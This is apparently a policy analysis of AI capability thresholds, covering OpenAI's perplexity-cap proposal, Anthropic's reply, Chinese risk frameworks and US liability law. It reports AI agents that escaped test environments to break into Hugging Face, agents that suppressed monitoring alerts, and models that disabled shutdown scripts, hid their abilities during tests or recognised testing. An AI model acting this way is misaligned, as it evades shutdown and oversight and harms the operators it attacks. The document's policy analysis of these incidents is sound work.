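During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is small when p is high. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

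OpenAI measures this on its own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column assumes that these figures are per-token averages in natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
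|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The measure bypasses thresholds like CBRN-3 because it requires no threat model, baseline or trial with novices. Pachocki considers that an advantage because the next dangerous ability may be one that nobody is testing for. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he wrote in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He also expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make threat-based tests less reliable.

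Pachocki's plan would also change what a developer must do to pass a limit. Developers would wait until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Better filters for biology questions would not be enough. The plan is therefore mainly about keeping control of AI, whereas the 2025 determinations were about people misusing it.

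It is also incomplete. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is too harsh on Pachocki's version. That version would stop development at a fixed number until developers met a stated condition, but nobody can break the rule yet because neither the number nor the condition has been set.

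Companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses are 0.75 and 0.60. A rule that loss must not fall below 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first, although they are equally good. The companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company currently uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

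### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises these drawbacks.

First, a limit on pretraining loss would not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems through reward and feedback. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries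 a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The first drawback would have mattered in biology, because a perplexity limit would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 alike. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, although GPT-4o scored only 127 for capability. Yet o3 was already close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology.

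Much of the progress appears likely to continue under a cap. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less, since companies would concentrate on whatever the cap didn't cover.

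Pachocki acknowledged some of these problems himself, including that the measure is far removed from tests whose results guide a developer's decisions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think a cap would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing down. They consider a numerical cap harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. But they note that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. A developer could presumably exploit this by training a model to be bad at predicting words containing Z, which would worsen its score on ordinary text but do little harm to its abilities.

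Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of its most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold California's law uses to identify frontier models.

Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would cover much of what perplexity misses, but they again require judgement. Anthropic and METR had already struggled to tell whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, even with far more data than a treaty inspector could expect to have.

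## Do Chinese developers recognise the same reference points?

Chinese researchers and at least one leading Chinese developer assess dangerous capabilities using much the same methods and terms as American companies, but they have not adopted the American companies' thresholds. The closest known equivalent to a capability-threshold determination by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu (also called Z.ai) came in August 2026, when Zhipu held back a model's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills.

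### Yellow and red lines

The closest Chinese counterpart to a frontier safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025 and released version 2.0 a year later. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings, each based on a specific scenario in which a model could help cause one.

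The yellow line draws partly on Anthropic's work. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out the idea, presents it as a way to "complement and extend" existing frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The study that accompanied the first version of the Chinese framework also cites OpenAI, Google and METR.

To place a model, an assessor considers what it can do, who might cause harm with it and where people will use it. The answers put the model in one of three zones:

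- **Green:** the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control how people use the model.
- **Red:** the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

The red line is less absolute than its name suggests because work can resume, much as it can under OpenAI's Critical threshold. Crossing the yellow line always calls for stronger safeguards, whereas reaching Google DeepMind's similar alert threshold may lead only to more testing.

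### What the Shanghai study found

The accompanying study, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered 18 models, eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba and ten from Western companies. The lab gave each test an overall rating on a six-step scale from green to red.

| Area | What the models had to do | Overall rating out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Break into servers and find a hidden piece of text | 2 |
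| Hacking | Analyse a flaw and write a working attack without help | 2 |
| Biology | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 2 |
| Biology | Answer, or refuse, questions about hazardous knowledge | 3 |

No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking either, although newer models tended to get worse safety scores in that area. For biology and chemistry, the lab was "unable to rule out" that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need detailed threat modelling to say more.

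The wording is almost the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but the doubt is about a lower line. The doubt also had no direct consequence, because the lab was testing other organisations' models and could not put safeguards on them. Anyone could already download at least five of the models in doubt, since "most" of 18 means at least ten and only five of the 18 were closed. Controlled deployment, the remedy for the yellow zone, was no longer possible for those models.

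The study's assessment was more cautious than those of some developers. Its Western models included Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left on ASL-2, and o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High. At least two of the ten Western models must have been among those in doubt. This doesn't prove the developers wrong, since a model can trigger an early warning and still be below CBRN-3 or High. The study also left out Claude Opus 4 and o3, so it can't be used to check the decisions about those two models. Because the knowledge test counted refusals, it partly measured safeguards that users of an open-weight model can remove.

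Like Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, another Chinese institution, works on evaluating frontier risks. In February 2026, researchers led by the institute published a separate evaluation framework, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

### Official texts and industry promises

The main official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards. China's internet regulator guided the project, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 a year later.

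None of the versions is a law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as a "toolbox". The legal scholar Wen Yuheng gave version 3.0 a little more weight in a state television interview, which 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces. He said that it is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

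Version 2.0 of TC260's framework introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the grade depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A capability threshold depends only on what the model can do. The same model could therefore get a higher grade as part of a national power grid than as a tutor in a single school, while Anthropic or OpenAI would give it the same label in both cases.

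TC260's concerns have moved closer to those of the American companies. Version 3.0 calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk and warns that AI is beginning to improve itself. It also describes models that disable shutdown scripts, hide their abilities during tests, and break out of a test environment into real outside systems to get better scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no company, but the last closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. If TC260 had that incident in mind, Chinese officials have used an American company's experience as a reference point for a danger, though not for a threshold.

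China may also be building a way to check companies' claims. Version 2.0 recommended a safety assessment system, though the Carnegie Endowment cautions that the science of measuring these risks is immature in China, as elsewhere. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at a research academy that helped write version 3.0 described a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53, so a Chinese system with third-party verification would be stricter in that respect.

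In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. The commitments were general and covered matters such as testing, data security and openness.

### What the four developers have disclosed

None of the four companies was among the twelve whose safety frameworks METR compared in 2025. But they have disclosed some dangers, and two of them have changed how they train or release models.

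In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that users could get around the safeguards of its R1 model, that better reasoning makes harmful plans more workable, and that further training can weaken the protections of a model anyone can download. DeepSeek did not compare R1 with a stated level of danger, so this frank warning was not a determination. For Alibaba, the Shanghai study provides an outside assessment of six models, but that does not replace a decision by the company.

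Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a 47-page technical report, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Government testers found it weaker at hacking than the best American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. But the testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

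As a safeguard, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it did not declare a threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much hacking skill Moonshot considers safe, or what it would do if a later model became better at hacking despite the filtering.

Zhipu went furthest of the Chinese developers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu had specifically trained it to find them. Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, as saying that to his knowledge no Chinese developer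 had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. It also reports that Zhipu published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

Zhipu's announcement came a week after OpenAI first expressed doubt about GPT-6 Astra, but there is no evidence that one prompted the other. OpenAI compared Astra with a written threshold, while Zhipu acted on a general worry about misuse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking tools. A short delay makes some sense for hacking, since defenders can use the time to fix flaws, but it would achieve little in biology, where there is no equivalent of a software patch.

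### Zhipu's case for a lower line

In November 2026, Zhipu and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It takes its red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing them at a lower capability level than a hosted one.

For example, suppose two models could each help 100 would-be attackers with their safeguards off. One is a hosted model whose filters stop 95 of them, so five get help. The other is an open-weight model whose users remove the filters, so all 100 get help. To be as safe as the hosted model, the open-weight model would have to be weak enough to help only five attackers even with its safeguards off.

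Anthropic and OpenAI test models that rarely refuse, so they should give both models in the example the same label and then ask whether the safeguards are good enough for release. In the Zhipu framework, by contrast, the label can depend on how the developer releases the model, so "yellow" will not mean the same level of ability for every model. A yellow-zone model may be released in stages or to approved users, while a red-zone model must wait.

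It may not mean the same in every country either. Tse and colleagues would also consider how well a society can withstand the harm, which depends, for example, on whether its DNA suppliers screen orders. That is reasonable for a national regulator, but for an international red line it is unclear whose defences count, because people everywhere can download the weights and a pandemic would spread across borders.

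Another recommendation could weaken the lower line. Zhipu and Concordia AI would have developers compare an open-weight model with existing tools and proprietary models, and would allow lighter measures for models well below the closed frontier. By late 2026, a model as capable as Claude Opus 4 would be well below that frontier and might qualify for lighter measures, even though Anthropic had thought the same abilities called for ASL-3 protections. Hosted models are also a poor baseline because their filters keep attackers from getting much of the dangerous help. The framework warns that small increases in risk can add up and asks developers to review their thresholds periodically, but it does not set a fixed baseline.

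The document also makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to applying them to its next model. It presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but does not say which zone the model was in.

### Could both sides accept the same line?

The case for common reference points is strongest on testing. Zhipu and Concordia AI cite OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss-120b and recommend the same kind of test for open-weight releases. They also draw on Anthropic's research into filtering training data. But they discuss neither the Claude Opus 4 decision nor the ChatGPT agent decision, so Chinese developers can evidently use American developers' methods without accepting their conclusions about thresholds.

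Leading Chinese and international researchers also called for red lines in a "Shanghai Consensus", which they signed at a dialogue alongside the World AI Conference in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But the phrase has more than one meaning in China. In the Shanghai framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome. In the television interview about TC260's version 3.0, the presenter used it for things that people who download open-source models must not do, according to the longer version in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Two governments could therefore both promise to respect red lines while one restricted developers and the other restricted users.

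Open weights are a harder obstacle to agreement than differences in terminology. The safeguards attached to ASL-3 and High depend largely on filters that the developer runs, so a treaty that required them would in effect forbid the release of open weights above the threshold. This would mostly hurt companies whose strategy is to give models away. Zhipu and Concordia AI see open release as a way to spread the benefits of AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably suspect that an American threshold would protect American market share as well as the public.

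TC260's priorities add to the difficulty. It calls promoting AI innovation and development the foremost task, and it lists countries' use of export controls to cut off chip and software supplies among the safety risks. From that point of view, American policy is one of the dangers a safety framework should address.

The mistrust is mutual. Forkast reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. TC260 complains that companies with closed models design their safety mechanisms alone, under opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. TC260's complaint is a serious problem for the 2025 determinations, because Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much of the evidence and reasoning behind them.

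Independent testing could reduce the mistrust, but so far it works better for Chinese models than for American ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, scored Kimi K2 Thinking at 50.5% on a hacking test, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4 and 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. Anyone, including a Chinese institute, can download the two Chinese models and repeat the test with the safeguards removed, but doing the same with Claude Opus 4 requires Anthropic's agreement. If American companies want Chinese developers to accept a red line based on American models, they will probably have to let a tester trusted by both sides examine those models without safeguards.

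## Can a determination be used against the developer in court?

Yes, people who sue a developer in the United States can use its determination as evidence that it knew about a danger, even if the developer wrote only that it "cannot rule out" the danger. But a determination does not prove that the developer was careless or that its model caused the harm. It is most damaging to a developer that announces a danger and then fails to act on it.

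### The developer's own statement

US courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that its content is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them. For a company, these include what it publishes, what its authorised representatives say, and what its employees say about matters within their jobs. A system card clearly qualifies. The comment by OpenAI's Boaz Barak that releasing ChatGPT agent without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" probably does too.

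The developer can still argue that its statement was mistaken or overcautious. If a plaintiff quotes only part of a document, Rule 106 lets the developer add whatever else fairness requires. For example, if a plaintiff quoted Anthropic's sentence that it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic could add the later passage about how difficult it was to be certain.

Rule 407 limits the use of repairs made after an injury as evidence. If a shop mends a loose step after a customer trips on it, the customer cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because allowing this would give owners a reason to leave steps broken. The rule does not cover precautions that a company takes before an injury, so it would not keep the ASL-3 decision of May 2025 out of a case about a later attack.

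This rule can bar evidence of a measure in one case but not in another. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In a federal case about that break-in, Hugging Face could not use the change to prove negligence, but the victim of a break-in in 2027 could, because the change would have come before the injury. Many federal courts also apply the rule to repairs but not to the investigations behind them, so OpenAI's August report on what went wrong might be admissible in both cases.

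State courts have their own rules. California's are similar, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the protection for repairs does not extend to strict product liability claims, in which even a careful maker can be liable for a defective product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, includes such claims.

### How much does "cannot rule out" help?

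To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it fell short of reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. The hedge in a precautionary determination weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

Courts are often reluctant to blame a company for a crime that somebody else committed, unless the company could have foreseen it. A developer that wrote in its determination that it could not rule out its model helping a novice make a biological weapon will struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Still, a general warning like this is weaker evidence than a specific one, such as a report about a particular user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI called her report about a user "extremely serious and troubling"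 and then did not restrict the account.

The hedge also gives the developer limited help in showing reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the harm's probability multiplied by its size. This is essentially the cost-benefit rule that justifies precautionary determinations, so a developer can be negligent for omitting low-burden safeguards even when it is unsure whether its model is dangerous. The plaintiff would still need evidence of the probability, since "cannot rule out" is not an estimate of it.

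The doubt helps the developer most on causation. The plaintiff has to show that the attack probably would not have succeeded without the model. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 would-be attackers succeed without a model and 20 succeed with it. Ten of those 20 would have succeeded anyway, so there is a 50% chance that any one success was due to the model. In general, the chance is 1 − 1/u, where u is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. The chance exceeds 50% only if u is greater than 2. Many US courts have used this cutoff in cases about toxic substances.

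No developer has published a value of u for real attacks. Claude Opus 4's figure of 2.53 looks high enough, but it compares the scores of written plans. The 2026 laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better than those without it, would help the defence. A determination that a model "could" give significant help is even weaker evidence that it helped a particular attacker.

### When competitors did more

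Industry custom is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it does not settle the question. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges of coal in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Tug companies did not generally supply radios, but Hand, who also decided this case, held the owner responsible because a good set was cheap. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

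Suppose a developer sells access to a model as capable as Claude Opus 4 without any biology filters, and an attacker uses it. The plaintiff could point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards in 2025 when they were unsure whether their models had crossed a capability threshold. Rule 801(d)(2) would not cover those companies' statements, because the defendant did not make them. But the plaintiff could use the statements to show that the defendant had been warned, or ask an expert to testify about what careful developers do.

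The defendant might reply that three companies do not establish an industry custom, or that filters are impractical for a model anyone can download. The first reply is weak because, under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can require a cheap and available precaution even if few companies use it. The second is stronger, but it raises the question of whether the developer should have released the weights at all.

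The case can also work against the more careful developers. Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 security to withstand a government that specifically targeted it. Even if no competitor has stronger security, a court could find that Anthropic should have provided this protection if it was practical at a reasonable cost. Developers therefore cannot lower the legal standard just by relaxing their safeguards together, which makes custom more useful for red lines than it first appears.

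The Lines complaint also claims "negligent undertaking". Someone who takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increases the danger or if people relied on the work. A developer that announced safeguards and then let them lapse could face such a claim. For example, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off during many exchanges with contractors. If one of those exchanges had led to an attack, plaintiffs would naturally have cited the company's own designation first as evidence against it.

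### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

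The opening paragraphs rely heavily on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta writes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and then "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These paragraphs do not name the Preparedness Framework or any determination, but a determination would support the argument, since OpenAI had first designated a model as High in cybersecurity five months before the attack. It would not be conclusive, because a model's hacking skill does not show that it will attack someone without being told to.

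Bonta also used reports that OpenAI published after the break-in. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists claims under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and none under SB 53, so the suit is not an ordinary negligence case. One allegedly unfair practice is developing highly capable models without safeguards that match the level of risk. Matching safeguards to risk is also the central principle of a frontier safety framework, so a ruling for the state could make this a legal duty without adopting any developer's threshold.

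In part of the complaint, Bonta criticises OpenAI for removing protections while it experiments with its models, but tests of dangerous capabilities depend on removing them. The state's case is stronger on containment, because a company can test an unprotected model responsibly if it isolates and monitors the model.

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also wants the surrender of related profits and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, but the order to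 change its practices probably matters more to OpenAI.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state had singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. If other laboratories do have the same problem, that might help show that OpenAI followed industry custom, but under *The T.J. Hooper* this would not be a complete defence.

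Other plaintiffs have used developers' statements in similar ways. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, and cited its admissions about the break-in, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin LLP, 2026), from four advocacy groups suing five leading AI developers, quotes the companies' leaders on the chance of catastrophe.

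Some of the states ask for remedies that would take decisions away from OpenAI. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some demands in the October suits would restrict self-improving models unless someone can show that they are aligned with human values. Such an order would work much like a red line with the burden of proof on the developer, but it would bind only OpenAI.

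### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The clearest attempt to hold a developer to a determination came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. SB 53 had required OpenAI to follow its published framework since January.

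The missing safeguards concerned the model's own behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

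Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Midas Project's argument is better, even if OpenAI's reading was sincere. If a company can wait until it announces a product to explain what its promise meant, it can always choose a meaning that excuses a breach. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a regulator could treat safety frameworks the same way.

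The hedge could matter more here than in a negligence case. If a framework requires safeguards for any model that "reaches" High, a developer that only treats its model as High could argue that the duty never began. OpenAI did not use this defence in its reply to Nolan, but a law that enforces companies' promises should rule it out by giving a precautionary designation the same legal effect as a finding.

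The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the July break-in and relied on older laws. The allegation therefore showed how a determination could trigger a legal duty, but it set no precedent for how strictly courts will enforce such a duty.

### Antitrust law and common limits

Developers that adopt the same limits face a different legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

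American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, but it lets competitors reach the same decision independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. OpenAI therefore took little antitrust risk when it applied precautionary safeguards two months after Anthropic did. A promise between the companies to hold back any model above a certain capability level would be riskier, and OpenAI's November proposal for common limits is closer to such a promise.

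A good motive would not necessarily make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend than one on when to release them, because it leaves the companies free to compete.

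Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Companies can also lobby together for a law, and antitrust doctrine largely protects such lobbying. So developers that want a shared red line have a legal reason to ask a government to draw it.

### Will lawsuits make developers less candid?

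A developer might fear that announcing a danger would help plaintiffs in court. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion in damages, safeguards reduce its probability from 2% to 0.5%, and the announcement raises the plaintiffs' chance of winning from 30% to 50%.

| What the developer does | Expected damages |
|---|---|
| No safeguards, no announcement | 0.02 × 0.30 × $1 billion = $6 million |
| Safeguards and an announcement | 0.005 × 0.50 × $1 billion = $2.5 million |
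| Safeguards, no announcement | 0.005 × 0.30 × $1 billion = $1.5 million |

Liability gives a developer a reason to add safeguards, but also a reason to keep quiet about why it added them. Keeping quiet saves the developer $1 million, which equals the maximum penalty under SB 53, so even if the developer were certain to be caught, the maximum fine would only just cancel the incentive.

The example probably exaggerates the benefit of silence. Plaintiffs can demand internal test results and emails, and a private warning that the company left out of its public documents may look worse than a published one. Declining to run tests is also risky, because courts deciding negligence also consider what a careful company would have found out. But a company can choose vaguer words, write less down or route sensitive discussions through its lawyers.

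The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI announced the Critical finding about GPT-6 Astra weeks after the break-in, when it already had reason to expect lawsuits. But California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control and obstructed the state's investigation.

Other laws encourage disclosure. A company selling shares can be liable to investors if it leaves out an important risk, which may help explain why Anthropic announced its automated research finding in a share prospectus. Within days, the advocacy groups used the prospectus against Anthropic, quoting its warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

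Disclosure duties can reduce the disadvantage of being frank, because every large developer must publish something. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI argued in August 2026 that SB 53 should go further, a year after lobbying against the law. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over its competitors. Even if they did, a disclosure duty would still make it harder for a developer to gain by staying silent.

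Another remedy is a safe harbour, which limits liability for companies that meet certain conditions. The RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would protect developers from some claims over professionals' use of AI if they published certain information about their models. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Both proposals would shield developers from liability for their conduct, which is more than is needed to encourage candour and could leave victims without compensation.

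Air accident law offers a narrower model. Plaintiffs cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a damages suit, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule could keep a developer's precautionary determination out of a case against that developer while leaving the test results available. The protection should apply only if the developer gave a regulator its full evidence and kept the promised safeguards running. Courts should still be able to consider the determination in cases against other developers, so that it can help establish what a careful company does.
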